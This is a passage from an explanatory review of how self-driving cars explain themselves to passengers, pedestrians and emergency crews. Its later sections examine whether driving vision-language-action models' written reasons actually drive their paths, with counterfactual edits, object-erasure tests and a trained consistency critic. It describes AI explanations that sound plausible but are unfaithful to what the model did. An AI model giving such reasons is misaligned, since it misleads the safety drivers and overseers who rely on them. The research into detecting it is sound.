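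The program then used Bayesian optimisation. It fitted a statistical model to the ratings to predict how the person would rate designs they had not yet seen and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. In each of this version's ten rounds, the program picked a design whose predicted ratings were either high or very uncertain, collected new ratings and updated the model. Because the most trusted design may not be the least tiring, the program looked for designs in which no rating could improve without another getting worse.

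Other participants started the tuning from a design by experts or from one they had made themselves. Some used one of those designs untuned on the first day, and one group had no display. Everyone then took a longer, three-minute drive. On the second and third days, the program adjusted the display again for a random selection of the people who had one, while the rest kept their first-day design.

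The average ratings in the group whose displays kept changing were:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Looks (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Among people whose displays stayed the same, perceived safety hardly changed over the three days, but ratings of the displays' usefulness and looks fell considerably. Their usefulness ratings averaged 4.9 across that period, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

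It is less certain that continued tuning increased trust. The two groups diverged after the first day on mental load, perceived safety, usefulness and looks, but the tests for a similar divergence in trust and predictability were not significant. The researchers also suspect that part of the benefit came from novelty and practice, since mental load and perceived safety changed mainly between the first two days. Mental load fell over time across both groups.

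Tuning from a random start produced higher trust, predictability and perceived safety than the experts' design. That design averaged eight experts' choices, so it may not exactly match what any one of them would have recommended. Starting the tuning from the experts' design shortened the search but did not reliably produce a better display than the unchanged design.

The study's comparisons between designs over the three days exclude the group without a display, so they can't show whether an ordinary display still helps passengers on the third day. Participants also had instructions to watch the whole journey attentively, which many robotaxi riders do not do.

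Another problem with using ratings as the target is that the program adjusts the display to raise trust regardless of how well the car drives. Colley and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or takeovers, and they warn that the design changes could affect how people monitor the car. A safer version would tune the display for comfort and accurate predictions of what the car will do, rather than for trust.

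### Passengers who cannot see the screen

These graphics don't help passengers who can't see them. Blind people and those with low vision could benefit greatly from driverless cars, but they can't look out of the window to find out why the car has stopped.

Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people in small groups, partly during a 50-minute van ride. The van had a human driver, who did not talk to the passengers so that the ride would resemble one in an automated car. The participants' average age was 56, and seven were totally blind.

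Many participants were ready to trust a driverless car because they already relied on drivers they couldn't see. One said that a car with a driver "might as well be driverless" for them. But Ma and colleagues think this trust could be fragile. A passenger who has a bad taxi ride can blame the driver, whereas one bad ride in a driverless car could put them off all driverless cars. That makes it important to explain unexpected manoeuvres.

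Participants wanted to be able to ask "what just happened?" after hard braking. One recalled how much it had helped when a companion told him someone had pulled out in front of them. They also wanted to hear about turns and exits, and to have a say in the route if there was an accident ahead. Getting out worried them more than the ride. For example, they wanted to know exactly where the car had stopped in relation to the front door, and one pointed out that a pole might block the car door.

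They didn't want a constant commentary. Two people said that hearing details they couldn't act on, such as the position of a bicycle, felt almost mocking because it reminded them of what they couldn't see. Others enjoyed hearing about their surroundings but wanted to be able to switch the descriptions on and off. Most preferred speech, which they already used with phones and screen readers.

Riders can ask Waymo's assistant about the journey whenever they choose, but it can't answer a question about hard braking because it lacks driving data.

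In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) examine how much information a car should give its passengers. They showed 35 people, 12 of whom had a visual impairment, three videos of the same simulated trip, each about six minutes long. The first level of information included only basic safety-related signals. The medium level added the car's manoeuvres and route updates, including the reasons for delays, such as an accident ahead. The high level also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

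Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.10 at the low level of information, 3.97 at the medium level and 3.94 at the high level. Participants also reported a better experience at the medium and high levels than at the low one. Perceived safety varied between the levels overall, but no two levels differed reliably. The amount of information had no reliable effect on mental load, although sighted people reported a higher load than people with visual impairments.

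The results for situation awareness are hard to interpret. Participants rated their understanding higher at the high level than at the low level, but scores on the questionnaire tend to rise whenever people receive more information, so they can't show whether participants knew more about the traffic around them.

The researchers conclude that people had reached "information saturation" at the medium level. That goes further than the experiment allows, because the levels differed in the kind of information as well as the amount. Hearing about a statue of Albert Einstein didn't increase trust, but more detailed reasons for the car's actions might have. A description of the destination is also most useful to someone about to open the door, but the ride was a video, so no participant had to get out. One blind participant particularly praised that description and asked for more information, such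 as the current speed. Another participant with a visual impairment wanted to turn off the sightseeing information.

A missing sound can also worry passengers. One sighted participant said that if no sound played promptly when a pedestrian appeared, they might fear that the car had not detected the pedestrian. Passengers who hear the car announce some pedestrians learn to expect an announcement for all of them. The designers could avoid this by announcing only changes in what the car does, such as stopping for a pedestrian, but passengers would then hear less about what it has detected.

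### Explanations that are always right

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote both the event and its explanation. When a voice said the road was closed because of an accident, the simulation included an accident. The results therefore show the effect of correct explanations, and a real car's explanations would probably do no better. A real car's explanation can also be wrong. In the phantom stop, for example, the car would tell a passenger looking at an empty road that it had stopped for a vehicle.

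People watching a video also don't feel the seat belt catch them and can't be hurt, so their ratings of safety and trust may not apply to a real ride. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of sound.

Putting people in a real car solves only part of the problem. An on-road study of windscreen graphics by Flohr and colleagues (2023) used real-time object detection, but with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. A display like that can show correctly that software has detected a cyclist. It can't show why the car slowed down, because a human made that decision. (The concept display that Motional and MIT tested is unusual because it drew on the planner itself.)

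Short studies would also seldom include a wrong explanation by chance. Suppose a commuter takes two rides a day, one ride in ten includes a stop that needs explaining, and the car gives the right reason nine times in ten. He would hear a wrong reason about once every 50 days. Researchers would have to follow him for months to learn how this affects his trust, or insert mistakes deliberately, as they already do when they test operators.

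## What should pedestrians and emergency crews be told?

A pedestrian who misreads a driverless car can walk in front of it, whereas a passenger who hears the wrong reason for a stop is usually in no more danger than before. The pedestrian has a second or two to decide, and she may never have seen a driverless car. She didn't choose the system, and nobody trained her to read its signals. She may be a six-year-old, or a tourist who can't read the local language. A signal for bystanders therefore has to make sense the first time someone sees it, whereas an operator can spend a morning learning what a hollow yellow circle means.

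A pedestrian needs less information than an operator. The reason for a stop matters to her only afterwards, if the car has hurt her. At the kerb, she needs to know whether the car will stop before it reaches her and stay stopped until she has crossed. Human drivers often signal this with a glance or a wave. Researchers have designed many substitutes called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are displays on the outside of a car for the people around it.

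### Lights, words, eyes and projections

The simplest design is a band of lights, on the bumper or all round the car, that pulses when the car is giving way. It requires no reading, but people have to work out what the pulsing means. Text avoids this problem for anyone who knows the language and can read it from across the street. Symbols, such as a walking figure, work across languages if people recognise them. The car can also project a zebra crossing onto the road ahead.

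Other designs imitate a driver. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a real automated car with either a light strip or a screen showing a pair of animated eyes. The eyes turned towards the pedestrian when the car was going to stop and looked away when it wasn't. According to their survey of earlier studies, text was the most straightforward signal in many cases, while humanlike signals tended to provoke strong reactions, with some people feeling safer and others feeling spied on.

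Eyes drawn on a self-driving car can also give a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. The car's sensors cover many directions at once, so where the eyes point doesn't indicate what the software has detected unless the designers link the two.

### "Stopping" or "walk"

A display can describe what the car is doing ("Braking") or instruct the pedestrian ("Walk"). The safety argument against instructions is that a car controls only its own movement. Suppose a car in the near lane stops and displays "Walk" while hiding a van that is approaching in the far lane. The advice would be dangerous, and it would also encourage the pedestrian to skip the check that might have revealed the van. A display reading "Stopping" would still be accurate. Ordinary brake lights, indicators and reversing lights also describe the car and leave other people to decide what to do.

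Colours can be ambiguous too. In the experiment by Gui and colleagues, a green strip meant the pedestrian should cross, but someone seeing it for the first time might think the car was about to go.

Instructions do spare the pedestrian from having to infer anything. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of message in virtual reality. The 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, crossed a two-lane road with a stream of automated cars in each lane. In every trial, the cars in only one lane gave way.

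| Messages on the cars | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Descriptions, near lane only | 8.9 s |
| Instructions, near lane only | 7.6 s |
| Descriptions, far lane only | 9.5 s |
| Instructions, far lane only | 9.1 s |
| Messages in both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s |

A message in one lane made people set off sooner, especially if it was an instruction in the near lane. When both lanes had messages, people waited longer than with no messages, perhaps because they had to reconcile conflicting messages. Participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than descriptions.

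But instructions misled people more often. This typically happened when cars in one lane gave way and displayed a message while cars in the lane the person had to watch kept going, much like the hidden van problem. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the dangerous lane and waiting for it. That measure would include someone who spotted a safe gap quickly, so it doesn't show that instructions would cause more collisions. Still, the result is what we would expect from the safety argument, and it means that a company choosing a display by its ratings could end up with the more misleading one.

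### Do pedestrians watch the display or the car?

*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research showing that pedestrians decide when to cross based mainly on a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion. It also cites evidence that external displays shorten a crossing by about one second.

Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car was giving way, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the light meant. Across the three roles, average perceived safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6 with the light, on a scale from −3 to 3. Trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and mental demand fell.

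The light had no reliable effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road or how long they took overall. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with it, while cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later. The design of the test may partly explain the pedestrians' result. The car that gave way to them did so only after 18 seconds, but on average they stepped out after 13 to 18 seconds, depending on what else was happening in the street, so some had apparently crossed in an earlier gap.

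Pedestrians therefore felt safer but didn't act differently. The experiment can't show whether their extra trust was appropriate, because the car stopped every time the light pulsed.

Displays seem to matter more in studies that ask people what they would do. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a questionnaire study with 153 respondents. In it, 41% said they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing in front of it, but this fell to 30% when the car had an external display. The share who would cross once they were sure the car had detected them rose from 22% to 28%. If people behaved this way, they would save time when the display was right but be less protected when it was wrong.

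### Is predictable motion enough?

If pedestrians already read a car's movement, engineers could concentrate on making that movement easy to read. A car that brakes early and stops well short of a crossing is clear to everyone nearby, including children and people who have never heard of light bands. *Defining an Evaluation Method* suggests that saving one second may not justify the cost of a display. Its baseline for comparing displays is a car that slows down, stops and rocks back slightly, as petrol cars normally do. Engineers could deliberately keep that small movement in an electric car.

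Colley and colleagues agree that people usually judge a car's intentions correctly from its movement, but they argue that slowing down is ambiguous because the car may be giving way, approaching cautiously or responding to uncertainty. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) likewise cites evidence that displays are most helpful when a car is moving slowly or its intention is hard to see.

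A stationary car can be even harder to interpret. An empty robotaxi beside a crossing would look the same whether it was waiting for the pedestrian, a customer or help from a remote employee. The strongest case for an external display is therefore narrow. Clear movement should come first, and a light could then show that a slow or stationary car is giving way and will stay where it is.

### Wrong signals, several people and blind pedestrians

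People who see a correct signal hundreds of times will probably stop checking it, just as operators seem to check a reliable adviser less. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that overly directive messages can prompt people to cross before it is safe.

Suppose a display saves one second per crossing but wrongly signals that the car is stopping once in a million crossings. (These figures are invented.) If one person in ten steps out without checking the car's movement, one person steps in front of a moving car for every 10 million crossings. Over those crossings, pedestrians save 10 million seconds of waiting, or about 116 days. If the display were wrong once in 10,000 crossings, they would save only about 28 hours for each person who stepped in front of a moving car. This calculation leaves out accidents the display could prevent, but it shows how reliable a signal must be when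 its main benefit is saving a second.

The display could give a wrong signal if it lights up when the car plans to stop and the plan then changes. Designers could avoid this by lighting the display only once the car is braking firmly, but the signal would then come later, when pedestrians could already see the car slowing.

A signal can also be right for one person and wrong for another. Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?*, point out that "Walk" doesn't show which of several pedestrians it is meant for. A child waiting on the opposite kerb, with another lane of traffic to cross, might think it is meant for him. "Stopping" is true for everyone who sees it, though they may still disagree about whom the car is stopping for.

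Researchers know little about how groups respond. Bazilinskyy and colleagues surveyed 19 people, mostly researchers. Nearly half had never studied interactions among several road users, and none did so regularly. About three quarters said the complexity of such studies was a barrier.

These lights and words don't help a blind pedestrian, and a stationary electric car makes very little noise. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech, as many blind passengers do. The choice between describing and instructing matters even more for a blind listener, who can't look for the van in the far lane. At a busy junction she may not know which car is speaking, or whether the message is for her. "The car on your left has stopped" would at least identify the car without promising that the whole road is clear.

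### Robots and drones

People have much less experience reading the movements of robots and drones. A small delivery robot may be able to turn on the spot, and a drone can move off in any direction, so the current movement of either is a poor guide to where it will go next. Showing people the planned path is more useful.

Walker, Hedayati and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018). Participants shared a workspace with a drone and wore headsets that added graphics to their view of the room. One design drew the drone's upcoming route in the air. Several designs helped people do their own work more efficiently than when they could judge where the drone would go only from the way it was facing.

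A warehouse could give its staff such headsets, but a passer-by won't be wearing one. A ground robot can instead project its path onto the floor, where everyone nearby can see it, although bright sunlight would make the image faint.

*Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) explores using drones to help people cross where there are no traffic lights. A drone above the road could in principle observe every lane, including the van hidden by the stopped car. That would weaken the main objection to "Walk", but only if the drone could observe all the traffic.

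### What emergency crews lack

Emergency crews can train on autonomous vehicles in advance and phone the companies that run them. Leh (2026) reports in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that crews in Austin, Texas, recently completed training on Tesla's Cybercab. But crews also have to approach, open and move vehicles that may be damaged or stuck, often in a hurry.

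On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was going to pick up a rider nearby. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the ambulance driver had to find another route, and a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it. Local officials said the delay did not significantly hinder the response.

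The ambulance driver needed to know whether the car would clear the road in a few seconds or stay there. A sign reading "Stuck, go round" could have provided this information, if the software had recognised that the car was stuck. Moving the car out of the way quickly would have been better. Texas is introducing rules that require robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

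### Sleeping riders

Firefighters in Los Angeles woke a man in a Waymo nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that a remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders, or about one every three days.

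The remote assistants can talk to the rider and look through cameras inside the car, but they often can't tell whether the rider is asleep, drunk or seriously ill, according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*, a Hungarian account of the same problem. Company rules often require them to call 911 if the rider doesn't answer, and the emergency crew then has to assume the worst.

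A display on the car could not have supplied the missing diagnosis, because neither the software nor the assistant had it. It could show when the trip ended and when the rider last moved or spoke, which is less than a taxi driver would find out by shaking the passenger's shoulder. Those facts would help a paramedic a little, but the assistant could give them to the emergency dispatcher before the crew set out.

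### The Cybercab's touchscreen

The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. If one stops in the wrong place, Tesla staff may be able to move it remotely, and a firefighter can sometimes move it with controls on the touchscreen. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an interview in which Austin's fire chief, Matthew McElearney, described the drawbacks of the touchscreen controls. They need power, limit the car's speed and take some finesse to use. Gloves, dust or sweat could make them harder to use. McElearney also worried that the car might move the wrong way.

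Tesla acknowledges in its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) that the low-voltage supply may fail after a collision, which would disable the touchscreen. It recommends against reconnecting the supply because of the risk of fire. Cutting the supply also disconnects the outside microphones and speakers, so a crew talking to Tesla through the car would need a phone or some other way to continue.

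Emergency crews lack a dependable way to move the car, which no display can provide. McElearney wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel. Touchscreen controls can also be available to the wrong person. TechSpot describes a rider who got into a Cybercab and found a virtual joystick on the screen for driving it.

The second is knowing whether the car might still move by itself. Tesla tells crews never to assume that a Cybercab will stay still, to block its wheels, and to wait for a Tesla employee to confirm that self-driving is off before doing much to the vehicle. An exterior signal could provide some of this information, and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis already have one. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), their hazard lights flash at about twice the normal speed when self-driving is off. At the normal speed, they can mean that the car is picking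 up or dropping off a passenger and may soon drive away. A firefighter who hasn't trained on the system could easily confuse the two.

The rule behind the signal is sound, however. Tesla tells crews to treat the car as self-driving unless its lights are flashing rapidly, so if the power fails and the lights go out, crews will assume that the car may move. A separate light used only for this signal would be easier to recognise. Displays for pedestrians should follow the same principle. They can light up to show that the car is giving way, but a dark display should never suggest that it is safe to cross.

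## What is lost when an explanation is simplified?

A label such as "stopped vehicle ahead" suits a busy safety driver because it leaves out nearly everything the car's software computed. But simplifying an explanation can mean leaving out minor causes, grouping details under a broader concept, or substituting a different reason. An explanation can stay faithful after the first two changes, but substituting a different reason makes it unfaithful, even if it looks just as short and sensible.

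### Leaving out, grouping and substituting

Suppose engineers replay the phantom stop and find two causes. (The details are invented.) The network classified a cloud of steam as a stationary vehicle, and without that "vehicle" the car would have driven on. The software had also estimated that the road was damp, so the car began braking half a metre earlier. The screen could have shown any of these messages:

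| Message | What it does to the full account | Replay without the thing it names |
|---|---|---|
| "Stopping for vehicle ahead" | Leaves out the damp road | The car drives on |
| "Stopping for obstacle ahead" | Groups vehicles with other obstacles | The car drives on |
| "Stopping for pedestrian" | Substitutes a person standing on the pavement | The car still stops |

The passenger would probably find the pedestrian message the most convincing, because he can see a pedestrian but no vehicle. The safety driver would also learn from it to expect stops near people on the pavement but not near steaming manholes.

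Leaving out details or grouping them can also go wrong. If the traffic light had also been red, either cause would have been enough to stop the car. "Stopping for vehicle ahead" would then be accurate, but the safety driver would wrongly expect the car to move off once the steam cleared. Grouping fails when the concept is too broad. "Obstacle" suggests that the car would also stop for a plastic bag, which may be false, and "stopping for safety" is so broad that it would fit any stop.

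In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) define three terms that help describe these mistakes. An object is "active" if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A "dormant" object has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian who might step off the kerb. A "distractor" is visible but could not plausibly affect the car. The pedestrian message presents a dormant object as an active one. Chembu and colleagues found signs of a similar tendency when they questioned ten AI driving models about street scenes. On average, the models were about seven percentage points less accurate on distractors than on active objects.

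A simplified explanation that names one main cause is accurate only if there is one. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia. The researchers erased one object at a time from 210 street scenes, filled the gap with realistic background and measured how far the model's planned path moved. In 70% of the scenes, one object's influence stood more than two standard deviations above the rest. The most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket. But when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there.

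A label naming a single object would therefore often leave out other causes that matter about as much. Panda and colleagues point out that a person on a crossing and two red lights all give the car reason to stop, so removing one of them may change little. Some of the instability could also be noise, because the model generates its paths partly at random. The researchers also didn't run the model as it normally works, since they gave it one still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras.

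### How to test whether a reason is faithful

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and arguing that testing faithfulness requires an intervention. A survey can show that people find a reason convincing, but to learn whether it is the real reason for an action, a researcher has to change something and see whether the action changes.

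There are two things to change. A researcher can edit the stated reason, for instance by replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", and leave the camera images alone. If the car still stops, its path didn't depend on those words. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied this idea to language models by cutting their written reasoning short or inserting errors into it, and then checking whether the final answer changed. (It also applies to the written reasoning of software agents.)

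The researcher can instead erase the pedestrian from the images and run the whole system again. A faithful system should no longer mention the pedestrian, and should drive on if nothing else requires it to stop. The two tests check different things, because the text can affect the path while describing something that isn't there, or describe the street accurately without affecting the path.

Heat maps that highlight the influential parts of an image show why explanations need to be tested. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps, also called saliency maps, by replacing an image-recognition network's learned settings with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map that reflected how the network worked should have changed completely. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges in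 the picture. These maps would have looked plausible to a person, since objects have edges. Other methods passed the test, but passing only shows that a map depends on the network in some way.

Panda and colleagues later argued that coloured pixels are hard to check in dense traffic, where one bright patch may cover parts of several objects. They added that blacking out or blurring part of an image can mislead, because the network may be reacting to the strange patch instead of the missing object. They therefore filled the gaps with realistic background.

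### Editing the reasons of four driving models

Many recent driving systems have explanations built into their output. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images, writes text about them and outputs movements, which for a car means a path for the next few seconds. The text might read "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", which seems to be what a safety driver needs.

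Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on such text. They used four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, which had further training by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). The scenes came from two collections of recorded driving, DriveLM with 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV with 349. For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back and recorded the new path. They made five kinds of edit:

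- **Delete** removed the text.
- **Filler** replaced it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap** inserted a decision from another scene.
- **Mistake** had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate** used a fixed template to contradict the decision.

A path can shift slightly when any word changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused:

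effect of an edit = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after the paraphrase

"Distance moved" is the average gap between matching points on the new path and on the path the model produced with its own text. To judge the size of an effect, the researchers divided it by the distance the path moved when they blanked all the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, the mistake edit moved the path 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The edit's effect was therefore 19.46% of the camera effect, the largest share in the study for any edit that changed the text's meaning.

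The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the camera effect:

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

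AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when their text was deleted than when its meaning was changed. For these models, having some text in the usual place seems to matter much more than what it says. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three edits to the meaning changed its path, while deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the mistake edit.

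Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving. The evidence is good for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo-1.5 it depends on whether blanking the cameras is a fair baseline. A car that perfectly followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" would end up only a metre or two from its original path, while a car with no camera images might do almost anything, so a low percentage is compatible with following the text completely. The mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than the paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a car that followed the new instruction from one that swerved the other way.

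The researchers then erased the objects that the models' text had named, for 425 combinations of model and object, leaving out ORION. They checked the edited images by hand. The new text consistently stopped treating the erased object as present, which suggests that the text describes what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text originally described nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no count, so it is unclear how common they are.

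### Did the cars go the way the text said?

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the original path. For every scene where the text said the car would move left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), so the Alpamayo models' text predicted their direction about as well as a coin toss.

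AutoVLA's result shows why it is risky to judge an explanation by how well it matches the action. Its text nearly always named the right direction, yet editing the meaning of that text barely changed the path. The text and the path probably both come from the same camera images and driving instructions, so they may agree even when the text has little effect on the path.

Alpamayo's poor result is less certain, because the endpoint of a path is a bad measure of a small nudge. Moving left within a lane that bends right can leave the car to the right of where it was pointing. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5. The text described a nudge to the left because of a bin jutting into the lane. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but relative to the lane the car did move left as described, from 0.96 metres right of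 the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

Even a gentle bend can cause this. A road that curves with radius *R* shifts sideways by about *d*²/2*R* over a distance *d*. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path. If the radius is 500 metres, a curve that a driver would barely notice, the shift is about 4.1 metres. A car that nudged 1.5 metres the other way would still end up on the "wrong" side. If most of Alpamayo's statements are about nudges, and roads bend left as often as right, the endpoint will agree with the text not much more than half the time, even if the car always follows it.

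This problem would affect AutoVLA less if its statements were mostly about turns at junctions. That seems likely on DriveLM, where the paths labelled left and right ended 7.06 metres apart at the median. For Alpamayo-1.5, the gap was 0.01 metres. Bends alone can't easily explain such a small gap, because bends in both directions should roughly cancel out and leave a metre or two between left and right nudges. But a car that nudges around a bin and then returns to the middle of its lane would end in the same place whichever side it passed.

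Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by having people compare the text with the path, using video and a view from above. They first discarded 50 of 150 explanations because the text was unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. People judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100. That isn't directly comparable with 46%, since the 100 include easy statements such as keeping to the lane, but it suggests that the endpoint test makes Alpamayo look worse than it is. A better test would measure the car's position relative to its lane throughout the manoeuvre.

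### Why other experiments give different answers

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested the direction of the effect as well as its size. They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road in a simulator and replaced its reasoning with text about a pedestrian or a stopped car. The model planned to travel 0.35 to 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. An instruction to accelerate had a smaller effect in the expected direction, adding 0.08 metres. The effects built up when the researchers let the model drive. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a stopped car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

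ORION failed the same test. The only invented text that made it brake more than usual was an instruction to accelerate. The researchers then tested text that ORION had written itself and that did slow it down. The same words shuffled into nonsense slowed it almost as much, and the single word "depicts" repeated over and over slowed it nearly twice as much. Yet ORION's unedited text had matched its driving better than Alpamayo's had. This agrees with what Manalu and colleagues found for ORION.

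The two studies also agree about Alpamayo 1.5 more than their conclusions suggest. In both, changing the meaning of the text changed the path. Nguyen and colleagues call this influence strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak, partly because the first group compared it with making no change and the second compared it with blanking the cameras. The simulator also looked unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model depend more on its text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

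However, when Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory reasons for the same scene, its path didn't change at all. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the text sometimes has no influence on the path, but not how often this happens.

Much of the disagreement comes from how engineers connect the text to the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the network produces the text and the path side by side from the same visual information. The path doesn't depend on the text, so editing the text can't change where the car goes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that the text strongly influences the action when the model has to write its reasoning before it generates the action. Even then, the text may not affect the action as a reader would expect. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that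 changing "grasp" to "release" in a robot model's reasoning did not move the action in the intended direction, and had less effect than gibberish.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examined the question by varying how driving models were trained. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to how well the models planned, while removing data on the car's motion and route made them plan much worse. The researchers suggested that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues object that this compares models trained in different ways. The comparison shows that a model can learn to drive without writing reasons, but not whether a model that does write them uses them.

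### Training a model to match its words

If text and driving come apart, developers could train them to agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried this. They began by comparing Alpamayo's answers before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving doesn't guarantee better reasons. (*RFEval* (2026) similarly found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning in language models.)

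Foutter and colleagues treat a faithful decision as a chain in which the camera image leads to a description of the scene, the description to a justification, the justification to a named manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre to a path. If the path comes from the manoeuvre, "turn right" has to produce a right turn, so a mismatch anywhere shows that the chain is broken. Consistency between the steps is necessary but not sufficient, because a network could compute the path straight from the images and generate a matching explanation alongside it. Only an intervention could expose this, such as changing "keep lane" to "turn right" and seeing whether the car turns.

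The researchers considered interventions impractical to use as a training target, so they trained a critic to check consistency instead. It is a smaller AI model called Pinocchio, and they built it in three steps:

1. They collected 40,000 examples of images, reasoning and paths. Some came from existing annotations and some from a driving model's own output, and the rest had errors that the researchers inserted deliberately.
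2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled five links in each example as consistent or inconsistent. Four were the steps of the chain, and the fifth compared the justification directly with the path. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.
3. Pinocchio learned to predict these labels. On 250 new examples, it reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, which gives equal weight to the consistent and inconsistent cases.

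They then trained a driving model with a reward that combined accurate driving with consistency. Leaving out a part for correct formatting, it has this form:

reward = −(path error) + the sum over the five links of λ × log *c*

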